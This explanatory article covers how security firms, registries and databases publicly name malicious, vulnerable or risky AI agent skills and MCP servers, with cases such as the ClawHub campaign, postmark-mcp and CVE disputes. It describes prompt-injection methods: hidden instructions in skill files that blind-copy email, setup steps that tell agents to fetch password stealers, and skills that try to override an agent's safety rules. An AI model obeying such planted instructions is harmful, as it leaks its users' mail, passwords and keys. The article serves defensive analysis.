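# Publicly naming unsafe AI agent tools and models

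## Agent tools, their registries and the people who publish warnings

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through software, for example by running commands or sending messages. Most agents depend on tools, skills, MCP servers and models that other people built and that are listed in a registry, a public catalogue where people or agents find and install them. Some of these components are malicious, and a larger number are carelessly built in ways that attackers can exploit. Public naming means publishing an adverse safety claim that identifies one of these components or its publisher, the person or organisation that put it in the registry. A prompt and accurate warning can keep people from having a password stolen or an account emptied. A wrong warning damages somebody's work and may lead to a lawsuit, and even a correct one can give attackers useful information.

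A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. The agent reads and follows the main text file, SKILL.md. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. For example, a calendar company might run an MCP server with one tool for listing appointments and another for creating them. The agent reads a short description of each tool and decides when to call it.

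Most of what researchers know about malicious skills comes from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. ClawHub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and held nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Snyk (2026), a company that sells software-security tools, reported in a blog post that in early February publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account at least a week old on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

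### How a text file does harm

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and, unless the owner restricts it, can access nearly everything the owner can. A skill has the same access. According to Snyk, this includes the command line, the file system, passwords and keys in configuration files, the ability to send email and chat messages, and a memory that persists between sessions. A malicious skill therefore doesn't need to break into anything. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, add that such a skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in, so its actions look like the owner's.

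Attackers can misuse this access with plain-language instructions alone. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), from Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill for writing sales emails that ended, after 672 blank lines, with an instruction to blind-copy every message and a research spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal found harmful instructions but no malicious code in 62% of the 6,637 malicious skills it had identified by October 2026.

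*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), an audit for Snyk by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, seems to contradict this. Every confirmed malicious skill in the audit contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also used prompt injection, which means planting text that steers a model away from what its user wants. Different definitions probably explain part of the discrepancy. Snyk's checker reports a "malicious code pattern" even when a skill's documentation merely contains a dangerous command for somebody to run, whereas VirusTotal doesn't count instructions in the documentation as code. The samples are also eight months apart.

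### What counts as public naming

Public naming means publishing an adverse safety claim about an identified component or publisher. Reporting that 13% of a registry's skills have critical flaws does not qualify, because it identifies no particular skill or publisher. Emailing the registry a list of malicious skills does not qualify either, because the list is not published. A registry that silently deletes a skill has also published no claim, though people who notice the deletion may draw their own conclusions.

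Publicity comes in degrees. The usual steps run roughly from the quietest to the loudest.

| Degree | What happens | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | A finder tells the registry or the publisher | Only the recipient |
| Warning label | The registry puts a caution on the listing, but people can still install the component | Anyone who opens the listing |
| Block | The registry keeps the listing and stops downloads | Anyone who tries to install it |
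| Takedown | The registry removes the component | Anyone who looks for it and finds it gone |
| Removal record | The registry leaves a notice of what it removed and why | Anyone who looks up the name later, including past users |
| Database entry | A vulnerability or malware database lists the component | Security tools and their users, well beyond the registry |
| Research post | A researcher publishes the evidence and names the publisher | The press, the public and the publisher's other users |

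The order depends on how widely each measure spreads the accusation and how hard the accusation is to retract. A takedown without a removal record fits this order poorly because it is harsher than a warning label but gives people less information. Someone who installed the skill last week has no way to learn that they should change their passwords.

Reporting malicious tools to a registry and naming them publicly can also overlap. Koi, a security company, sent ClawHub's security team a full list of the malicious skills it had found and published the same list on its website in *ClawHavoc* (2026). ClawHub later added VirusTotal scanning, which warns users about suspicious skills and blocks malicious ones (VPNCentral, *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*).

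### Who names, and what they stand to gain

Registries see every upload and can act within minutes, which no outsider can do. But a registry that issues a warning admits that its catalogue carried something dangerous, and a wrongly labelled publisher may leave or complain loudly. OpenClaw's foundation has been fairly open. It worked with staff of the chip company NVIDIA to release scanner verdicts on 67,453 skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes this dataset but does not estimate how many of the skills are malicious.

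Security vendors publish most of the warnings, and nearly all of them sell protection against what they report. Koi used its announcement to launch Clawdex, which checks skills against Koi's own database, and ended by inviting readers to talk about its commercial product. The Chinese antivirus company Antiy recommended its own endpoint software in *ClawHavoc*, its analysis of the same attacks. Snyk ended its warning with several paragraphs on its paid tools. VirusTotal offered in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) to build its scanner into OpenClaw's publishing process. *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*, published by iTnews, reported the resulting partnership.

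None of this makes the findings false. Koi and VirusTotal published the same digital fingerprints for the Windows and Mac programs used at the end of the attack, so anyone with a copy of the programs can check the fingerprints. The commercial interest shows in the emphasis on large totals and on being first. Snyk presented its work as the first comprehensive audit of agent skills, four days after Koi had announced an audit of every skill on ClawHub. Antiy credits Koi with discovering the campaign, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit OpenSourceMalware, a group that catalogues malicious packages.

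Academics have less to sell than vendors, but they also benefit from reporting a striking count. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, reports 49 as "likely malicious", a more guarded phrase than vendors tend to use. Vulnerability databases depend on trust, since a missing entry leaves users exposed and a bad one makes all the others less valuable. Governments have the widest audience and usually no product to sell. Their mistakes do more harm, because companies and public bodies treat an official warning as an order to stop using something, and a warning about a foreign publisher can look like trade policy.

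### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

According to Antiy, the first malicious skill on ClawHub was a supposed trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, which appeared on January 27, 2026. A few more followed over the next two days. On January 31, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Koi disclosed the attacks on February 1 and named the campaign ClawHavoc.

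The attackers disguised their skills as useful ones and targeted people with something to steal. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names were misspellings of ClawHub's name. Under "prerequisites" in each skill's documentation, the attackers told Windows users to download an archive and run the program inside. A password on the archive kept antivirus scanners from inspecting it. They told Mac users to paste a command into the terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer from the attackers' server. Atomic Stealer is commercial malware that rents for $500 to $1,000 a month and collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to other machines.

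VirusTotal examined one of these skills, which claimed to fetch data from Yahoo Finance. The package held almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. VirusTotal's analysts wrote that "the malware is the workflow". By February 2 they had looked at 314 skills from hightower6eu and judged all of them malicious.

The cleanup was quick but incomplete. The project announced on February 3 that it had removed the skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages from another account, with 14,285 downloads in total, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that eight of their confirmed cases could still be installed. Some of those eight followed patterns that OpenSourceMalware had already reported. The Snyk team took this as a sign that the field had no working way to get malicious skills removed after a warning was published.

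The problem also appeared outside ClawHub. In July, Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026) reported a sharp rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets, based on research by the security company ESET. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that fake copies of popular skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have been installing a password stealer on Windows since July, and that one copy was still on the registry skills.sh after passing three security scans.

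### Why the counts differ

Within a week of the disclosure, published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub included 341, 1,184, 76 and 1,467. All four come from careful work, but they measure different things.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | Malicious skills among those then in the catalogue | 341 of 2,857 |
| Koi, February 16 | The same, in a larger catalogue | 824 of more than 10,700 |
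| Antiy, February 5 | Malicious packages across ClawHub's upload history | 1,184 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 5 | Skills with a malicious payload that a person confirmed | 76 of 3,984 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 5 | Skills with at least one critical issue, by automated scan | 534 of 3,984 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 5 | Skills with a security issue of some kind, by automated scan | 1,467 of 3,984 |

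Koi counted 341 malicious skills, which made up 12% of the catalogue that day. Of these, 335 belonged to the main campaign and six used other techniques. By mid-February the number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to under 8% because the catalogue grew faster than the malware. Someone quoting Koi could therefore accurately say that the problem was getting worse, based on the count, or getting better, based on the share.

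Antiy searched ClawHub's history, so its count of 1,184 malicious packages includes some that ClawHub had already deleted. It attributes the packages to 12 accounts, two of which supplied 1,067 of them. Most of the 1,184 were not among the 3,498 skills left after the removals, so it would be wrong to divide the two numbers and conclude that a third of the registry was malicious. Antiy also doesn't say whether it counted two versions of one skill as one package or two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each skill once, regardless of versions, and found critical issues in only 534 of the skills ClawHub had hosted up to February 3. If Antiy counted versions separately, that would explain much of the gap between the two figures, and uploads in the last two days may account for some of the rest.

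The figure of 76 is a minimum, because the Snyk team confirmed these cases by hand and wrote that they had no time to review everything their scanner had flagged. The figure of 1,467 is much broader. It includes skills that handle passwords carelessly, fetch web pages that an attacker could tamper with, or have access to money, so a skill for tracking subscriptions could be counted.

The headline of Snyk's blog post announced "1467 Malicious Payloads", about 19 times the confirmed figure, and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The technical report puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub skills; 36% is the share with a security issue of any kind. The body of the post gives the correct numbers, as does a later Snyk page, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, but people who read only the headline were misled about the extent of a real problem.

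### Error, liability and attacker uplift

Unlike a wrong total, which misleads people about a registry, a wrong name can harm a particular person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues listed eight live skills as malicious but noted that two of them took "no malicious action per se", although both inserted hidden characters into the agent's messages and tried to override its safety rules. Snyk's blog post named the skills but left out that note. Snyk also told readers to remove any skill from four named accounts, which extended the claim from the skills its researchers had examined to everything those publishers had made. It attributed more than 40 skills to one account, zaycv, whereas the technical report attributes that many to one malicious party and Antiy found 19 packages under that account. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* was more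 careful, saying that a second account using the same malicious website as the first might belong to the same attacker, or that two attackers might be sharing a service.

People who publish warnings can be sued if a warning is wrong or is alleged to be wrong. The owner of a throwaway account that spread Atomic Stealer is unlikely to come forward and sue, but a company with a real product and a lawyer may sue a vendor that calls the product malware, even when the vendor is right. A researcher who expects this may publish no warning, or one too vague for users to act on.

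Even people who are sure of their facts worry about attacker uplift, the help that a published finding gives to people who want to cause harm. Koi published the attackers' decoded commands and mentioned that one of their servers was still responding. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gave web addresses for eight live malicious skills so that people could avoid them, but withheld other examples that were still active or contained sensitive information. Attackers changed their methods over the year. By August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* was describing a group that cloned harmless skills and added the malicious code only later, which defeats a check made at upload. Nobody has shown whether the group learned this from published research.

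## Malicious, vulnerable or risky: three different claims

A researcher who warns people about an MCP server that sends email may be making any of three claims. The server may be malicious, written by its publisher to copy every message to an outside address. It may be vulnerable, with a mistake in it that lets a stranger read its owner's mail. Or it may be risky because it can send messages without asking first, as its documentation explains. All three are safety problems, but different people are to blame for them and they call for different responses.

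A component is malicious if someone built or altered it to do harm. It is vulnerable if it has a weakness that others can exploit, and risky if its permissions or design expose users to harm even when it works as intended.

| | Malicious | Vulnerable | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would prove it | Harmful behaviour, plus signs that someone intended it | A working attack, or an analysis of the code showing that one is possible | The component's permissions or design, and a realistic way for them to cause harm |
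| What would refute it | The behaviour was an honest mistake, or users knew of it and agreed to it | The attack fails, or gives the attacker nothing new | The component lacks the permission, or a safeguard prevents the harm |
| Whom it blames | Whoever added the harmful part, who may not be the publisher | The developer, for a mistake | Often nobody |
| What users should do | Remove it, replace exposed passwords and keys, and look for damage | Install the fixed version, or stop using the affected feature until there is one | Restrict its permissions, require approval for each action, or accept the risk |

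"Malicious" is the hardest of the three claims to prove, because code shows what a program does but seldom why someone wrote it. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) called a skill malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing passwords, and appeared to be built for deliberate abuse. They started with 98,380 skills from two registries and ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious in isolated environments, with fake keys as bait. Two reviewers then confirmed 157 as malicious. Of these, 115 did things their public descriptions gave no hint of, which is good evidence of intent, but the other 42 had no such hidden features.

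It is also hard to prove that a skill is harmless. Each test run lasted no more than 60 seconds. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the skills they hadn't confirmed, they found that about 2% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold.

Confusing the claims leads to bad advice. Someone who hears that a malicious package is only vulnerable may wait for an update and install the attacker's next release. Calling a bug malicious accuses its developer of something close to a crime. Snyk's scanner rates malicious code as critical and careless handling of passwords as high, but the company's headline about ClawHub merged the two categories.

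### What the CVE rules cover

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly disclosed security flaws standard identifiers, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and publish a record for each flaw. They must follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25, 2026.

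The program defines a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", causing damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker could read private data, change data or stop something from working. The definition also includes conditions or behaviours that let someone break a security policy, even an unwritten one.

Rule 4.1.7 forbids CNAs from classifying "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. One of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, math-calculator, was presented as an arithmetic tool but gave an attacker control of the user's computer. The attack was the skill's purpose rather than a flaw in it, so users can't expect a fixed version.

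Under rule 4.1.8, however, CNAs may treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to be malicious. The rule's examples include backdoors and supply-chain compromises, in which an attacker tampers with software before it reaches users. The exception probably exists because a tampered product usually has clean versions before and after the bad ones, and a supplier who can publish a fix. In November 2025, attackers compromised the genuine MCP server of Postman, a developer-tools company. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, lists only versions 2.4.10, 2.4.11 and 2.4.12. The word "may" leaves the decision to each CNA, so the absence of a CVE record is weak evidence of whether a component is malicious.

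The rules also help distinguish vulnerable tools from risky ones. CNAs should normally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if the settings are surprising or poorly documented, but may decide otherwise when a default is consistently well documented and widely known. An MCP server that can delete files without user confirmation might therefore count as vulnerable if this is undocumented, and as merely risky if there is a prominent warning. The program expects disagreement about such cases and has a procedure for disputing records.

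If a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue. This default is sensible for vulnerabilities, because the worst outcome of a mistaken record is that a developer is wrongly blamed for an error, but it would be a poor one for claims of malice.

### Databases of malicious packages

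Malicious packages have their own databases. The main shared one is the malicious-packages collection, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has run since 2023. It excludes vulnerability reports and publishes its entries through OSV. OpenSSF (2023) calls a package malicious if it meets two conditions. First, it must cause damage serious enough to require a security response, or send out identifying information that an attacker could use directly against the victim. Second, it must break the registry's terms or be something the registry could reasonably be expected to remove.

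Intent does not appear in this definition. OpenSSF looks at what a package does, which makes entries easier to justify, but it also means that an entry doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. Two npm packages recorded in 2026 show the difference. (npm is the main registry for JavaScript software, and many MCP servers are available there.)

The package mcp-server-postgres imitated the name of an official MCP server. When installed, it sent the computer's name, the working directory and a few technical details to an outside address. Its author described it as a "canary" for studying how people install the wrong package by accident. Amazon Inspector, an automated security scanner, still reported it as a supply-chain attack, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026). OpenSSF's scope explicitly includes the activity of security researchers, so a benign motive would not have put the package out of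 scope.

The other package, mcp-server-pg, claimed to collect "anonymous diagnostics", but according to OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026), it gathered data including email addresses, GitHub logins and cloud account names. OpenSSF does not consider usage tracking malicious in itself, but these details could help an attacker impersonate or deceive the developer, even if the package sent no passwords or keys, as it claimed.

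According to OpenSSF's *How to contribute*, people can add to the collection by submitting one report, importing a batch, or connecting an automated feed with a low error rate. Each record covers one package and gets an identifier beginning with MAL. A full record can include affected versions, file hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file's contents change), web domains and the evidence from each reporter. OpenSSF replaces each reporter's summary with a standard one, so the title reads "Malicious code in" followed by the package name, regardless of how strong the evidence is. When a whole report proves wrong, OpenSSF marks it as withdrawn and keeps it on file.

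GitHub imports these records into its own database, and its Dependabot service can alert developers whose projects use a listed package. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that human reviewers check the package name, affected versions and severity before GitHub publishes a reviewed vulnerability advisory. Malware advisories go out without that check because a package could be stealing passwords while its advisory waits for review. To limit the damage from bad data, GitHub stops the whole import if it contains more than a set number of new advisories. It also records where each advisory came from and can reverse a whole batch at once.

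GitHub justifies the difference by describing malware as close to a yes-or-no question. That is true of a password stealer, but less so of the "canary". In identical text on mcp-server-postgres and mcp-server-pg, GitHub tells users to treat the whole computer as compromised and replace every password and key on it. This is prudent advice if nobody knows what a package did, but it goes far beyond what the behaviour reported by Amazon's scanner would require.

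The combined system covers eight package ecosystems, including npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python software, but no registry of skills. A malicious skill can therefore be excluded from the CVE Program under rule 4.1.7 and also be missing from the databases meant to fill that gap.

### postmark-mcp: harmful from one version onward

The npm package postmark-mcp let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing message to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025. Koi discovered the change and described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

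The claim that version 1.0.16 was malicious is about as well supported as such claims get. Anyone could read the added line, and an email tool has no legitimate reason to send every customer's messages to a stranger. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on September 26, lists versions 1.0.16 and later as malicious, but not earlier ones.

It is less certain who added the line. Koi blamed the package's developer, who had published under his real name. The receiving domain appeared to be another of his projects, and when Koi contacted him, he deleted the package without replying. NopalCyber, another security company, instead reported that someone had compromised the publisher's account, and advised against trusting even the earlier versions. Koi's evidence points to the developer, but an intruder who controlled his accounts could have done the same things. A warning that described the code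 without saying who added it could have protected users just as well.

A careless warning, such as "Postmark's MCP server steals email", would also have blamed the wrong company. The attacker was impersonating Postmark and, according to Koi, had copied the code from Postmark's genuine GitHub project, which had the same name. Postmark had to announce that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm.

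The case is also ambiguous under the CVE rules. Rule 4.1.8 would allow a CNA to record the package if it is considered a tampered copy of Postmark's code, but rule 4.1.7 would exclude it if it is considered the attacker's own product, built for theft. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists no CVE identifier.

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. That estimate deserves some caution, because ThaiCERT put total downloads before the removal at 1,643, and some of those may have been of clean versions. Deleting the package did not stop installed copies from forwarding mail.

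### Cloned skills that changed after people installed them

The version number of postmark-mcp changed when the package became harmful, but the cloned skills that TechRadar reported in August 2026 had no such marker. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered them on the registry skills.sh under a similar name.

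| Date in 2026 | What the attacker or the platforms did | What an accurate warning could have claimed |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | The unaltered copies began to show installs on skills.sh | The publisher is impersonating Paperclip |
| July 6 | The attacker added malware elsewhere in the same code repository | The repository is malicious, but the skill files are still clean |
| July 11 | The attacker added setup instructions that told agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys | The skills are malicious |
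| August 2 | skills.sh's owner Vercel, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories | Copies made since July 11 are still dangerous |

The attacker registered a look-alike web address on July 2, so they probably planned the theft from the start. In that sense the skills were malicious before they contained anything harmful. But a reviewer examining the files on July 5 would have found exact copies of legitimate skills, and could honestly have reported them as clean. Impersonation was the only claim the evidence supported at that point, and it would have been enough to justify a takedown.

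Installs on skills.sh eventually passed 1.7 million. Zenity points out that this total combines several skills and doesn't count unique users. It also includes installs from before July 11, when the files were still harmless, so it isn't a count of victims.

Publishing only the name "Paperclip" would again have implicated the wrong party, because the genuine project is paperclipai/paperclip and the malicious copy was getpaperclipai/paperclip. Zenity published the full names, along with hashes of the skill archives and the dates it observed them. It also told defenders to search for the attacker's IP addresses only in combination with the domain name and time. Hosting companies can reassign IP addresses from one customer to another, so a match on the address alone might implicate an unrelated business.

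The same attacker put two packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, and both received OSV records. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious, and Zenity's timeline includes no OSV record for them.

### Placeholder domains that came to lead to scams

Programmers often put made-up web addresses in sample code as placeholders for users to replace. If nobody owns such an address, anyone can register it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub that cited placeholder domains redirecting visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, so only some visitors would see them, and Manifold observed them on Macs.

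The scam sites are malicious, but citing one in a skill is not evidence that the skill's author meant harm. Anyone who published a list of "349 malicious skills" would be accusing those authors of someone else's fraud.

Whether a skill is vulnerable depends on how it uses the address. If it tells the agent to open the page and follow the instructions there, whoever controls the domain can influence the agent, which is a weakness the author should fix. If the address only appears in an example that the user is supposed to edit, the danger is much smaller. In either case, the author can switch to an address such as example.com, which the internet's standards bodies reserve for use in examples. The figure of 349 is a count of citations, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular skill is vulnerable.

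A file hash also can't show that one of these skills has become dangerous, because the domain a skill cites can change hands while the skill itself stays the same. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages because the content can change after a review. A useful warning would include the domain and when it began redirecting people.

### A skill that is supposed to run system commands

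Some skills exist to run commands on their owner's computer. A system administrator might use one to restart servers or change network settings. The same skill could also wipe a disk, so it is risky by design, and an automated checker may well flag it.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, 762 skills triggered at least one alarm when the researchers ran them. The reviewers did not confirm 605 of these as malicious, and most of the 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. If the researchers had published all 762 names as malicious, about four in five of the accusations would have lacked proof. OpenSSF likewise doesn't treat hacking tools as malicious unless they run a harmful payload during installation.

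A reviewer has to decide whether the skill does anything its user hasn't agreed to. If a server-management skill also uploads the owner's passwords to its publisher, it is malicious. If it does only what it promises but lets text from a stranger's email decide which commands to run, it is vulnerable. If it runs only the commands its owner requests, it is risky, and a warning should describe it that way. Antivirus companies have long used the label "potentially unwanted program" for software whose classification is disputed, and courts have had to consider what the label means.

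An audit on skills.sh shows how a label can suggest the wrong claim. The audited skill manages internet domains, and it reads local text files and inserts their contents into system commands without checking them. The audit describes a possible weakness that a third party could exploit only after getting hostile text into the owner's files. But it lists this under "prompt injection", which could give the impression that the skill's author planted hostile instructions, and it concludes that the AI "detected serious security threats".

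### Why a warning needs a version, a hash and a date

One component name can refer to both clean and harmful files, and two unrelated publishers can use almost the same name. A responsible warning therefore needs to identify the registry, the publisher's exact account name, the affected versions, the hash of the examined file, and the date. For postmark-mcp, it could read, "The npm package postmark-mcp, version 1.0.16 and later, released from September 17, 2025, copies outgoing email to an outside address," followed by the hash. A reader could check every part of that sentence, and the wording does not implicate Postmark or the package's first 15 versions.

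Dates matter even when releases have version numbers. In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to language models. PyPI (2026) reports that the malicious release was available for two hours and 32 minutes, and estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs automatically fetched the newest version. A developer whose server installs LiteLLM this way may not know which version it fetched, but can often find out when. Outside that window, LiteLLM is a legitimate tool with millions of installs a week.

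Reporters sometimes disagree about which versions of a package to flag. For mcp-server-postgres, Amazon's scanner flagged versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2, while GitHub flagged every version. GitHub's choice makes sense for a package that existed only to imitate another, but if npm gave the name to a legitimate developer, GitHub's record would cover that person's releases too. Flagging every version of Postman's server would have condemned a genuine product because of three bad releases.

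A precise report can still make a claim that its evidence doesn't support. In May 2026, Amazon's scanner reported version 0.136.3 of FastAPI, a widely used Python framework for building web services, as malicious. OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) gives the exact version and several file hashes. The evidence was that the release had added an undocumented optional dependency, a package called fastar. The report argued that whoever controlled fastar could run code on many computers, "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains". That is a possible risk, but nobody had shown that fastar or FastAPI did anything harmful. The record still carried the standard title, "Malicious code in fastapi", until OpenSSF withdrew it on May 26.

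## How the CVE system names flaws and handles disputes

OpenSSF withdrew its mistaken record on FastAPI within the month. The CVE Program, which is 27 years old and has published more than 300,000 records, is more reluctant to withdraw them. When somebody disputes a record, the program usually keeps it and adds a note that it is disputed. An agent registry that publishes warnings will also have to decide whether to withdraw disputed warnings or keep them with a note.

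The nonprofit MITRE manages the CVE program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it. The program has more than 530 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

### From a report to a published record

If a researcher finds that an MCP server lets strangers read its owner's files, the flaw gets a record in four steps under the CVE Program's current rules.

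1. The researcher reports the flaw to the CNA whose declared scope fits it best, often the company or project that makes the product. If the maker isn't a CNA, the researcher can go to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, which handles products that no other CNA covers.
2. The CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability, for which it needs reasonable evidence. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide instead.
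3. The CNA assigns an identifier, made up of "CVE", a year and a number. It can reserve one while the flaw is still secret, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists.
4. The CNA publishes the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. The record must name at least one product that has or may have the flaw, describe the problem, and link to a public source other than the record itself.

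For a flaw that isn't public yet, the rules set no fixed time limit for the decision in step 2. According to CVE Board minutes (2026), the 72 hours people often cite for an assignment should run from that decision rather than from the first report, but ambiguous wording makes this easy to misunderstand.

None of these steps requires coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees with the developer on when to publish it, usually after a fix. The program has no disclosure policy and doesn't require CNAs to adopt a particular one, though each CNA must publish guidance on how it works. A researcher can therefore publish a working attack before asking for an identifier. A CNA that didn't make the product should try to notify whoever did, but a CNA of last resort may skip this to save effort. MITRE (2026) leaves all coordination to the discoverer and the supplier.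 A CVE record therefore doesn't show that the developer had a chance to respond before publication.

### Disputed and rejected records

A CNA can reject a published record if, for example, it concludes that no vulnerability exists or that the record duplicates another. It must give a reason. The identifier stays in the list, marked REJECTED, so anyone who finds it later can see that the record is no longer valid.

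A record tagged DISPUTED is still published, but somebody contests it, and the CNA must explain why. Program members must show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*.

Section 4.6 of the rules allows anyone, including a developer or a user, to dispute the decision that a flaw is a vulnerability, the assignment of an identifier, or the content of a record. CNAs should first try to settle the matter with the people involved. If that fails, a separate dispute policy applies. Its first version, from the CVE Program (2022), set out the following procedure.

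The person disputing a record sent their reasons to the CNA responsible for it. The CNA had three business days to acknowledge the dispute and five more to decide it, although it could ask for more time. Anyone unhappy with the decision could appeal to the CNA's Root, then to the top-level Root above it, and finally to the Council of Roots, whose decisions were final. If the dispute was valid but the CNA refused to change the record, a CNA of last resort added the DISPUTED tag.

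A new version took effect on July 2, 2025. The CVE Program's newsletter *CVE Announce* (2025) acknowledged that many people had found the process opaque and likened it to a "black box". The revision gave clearer guidelines and defined new terms, including "adjudicator".

Developers can't veto a CVE record in advance. A participant at a program workshop said that if a supplier declines to write a record, somebody else will write it, and the supplier can then only dispute it (CVE Program, *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024*).

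### Why curl got a tag when it asked for a rejection

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. On August 25, 2023, he learned from a message to the project's mailing list that somebody had obtained a CVE record, CVE-2020-19909, against curl. Nobody had contacted the project beforehand, and he couldn't tell who had filed the record.

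In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, Stenberg (2023) recognised the bug as one that had been reported in July 2019 and that the curl project had fixed that September as an ordinary bug. One of curl's options sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. If a user asks for an extremely long wait, the number becomes too large for curl to store correctly, and curl may retry far too soon. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies CVE records and adds information such as severity scores, nevertheless rated the bug's severity 9.8 out of 10.

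Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused, arguing that the number overflow was a real weakness and could cause a denial of service by making curl repeat requests much more often than the user wanted. The record stayed in the list with a DISPUTED tag. The NVD, however, told Stenberg that it assumes the worst when information is missing, and it lowered the score to 3.3 (Stenberg, 2023, *Bogus CVE follow-ups*).

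A few months later, MITRE explained in a second case why it preferred a tag. In January 2024 another anonymous report became CVE-2023-52071, and Stenberg again considered it baseless. Curl, which had just become a CNA partly to prevent such records, asked for the record to be rejected. According to Stenberg (2024), MITRE replied that the issue deserved an identifier and that if curl rejected the record, the reporter would probably dispute that decision, "which will provide some confusion for the public".

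Stenberg found this absurd. He argued that some claims are wrong, and that tagging them as disputed treats them as one side of a reasonable disagreement. He also objected to having to prove there was no vulnerability when nobody had made the reporter show that there was one. After he published his complaint and Red Hat, curl's Root, took up the matter, MITRE changed the record to REJECTED.

A better argument for tags than avoiding confusion is that dishonest developers would delete true records about their own products if they could. Stenberg acknowledges that the system exists partly to prevent this, and CyberScoop quotes MITRE's Alec Summers describing the dispute policy as a check on CNAs that deny real flaws.

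Developers who dispute a record in good faith can also be wrong. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes a CVE record against ip, a popular npm package that can check whether an internet address is private. The maintainer called the security impact "rather dubious", asked for a disputed tag and archived the project. Users replied with examples of software that the bug would expose to attack.

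The 2022 policy's main example of a dispute is a case with "insufficient information to demonstrably prove one point of view over another". The first curl record comes fairly close to that description. Both sides agreed on what the code did, but not on whether it affected anyone's security. Tagging the record as disputed was defensible, and the score of 9.8 probably did more harm than the record itself. Rejection is better when anyone can check that a claim is false, for instance because the code it describes doesn't exist.

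A tag also helps only the people who see it. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) complained that disputes lack nuance, often stay open forever, and leave most users of the data unable to tell the difference. Some members of the CVE Board (2025) wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions on permanently disputed records. Others thought it more useful to publish both views and let people decide, since the same flaw can matter to one organisation and not to another.

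### Why so few records carry a disputed tag

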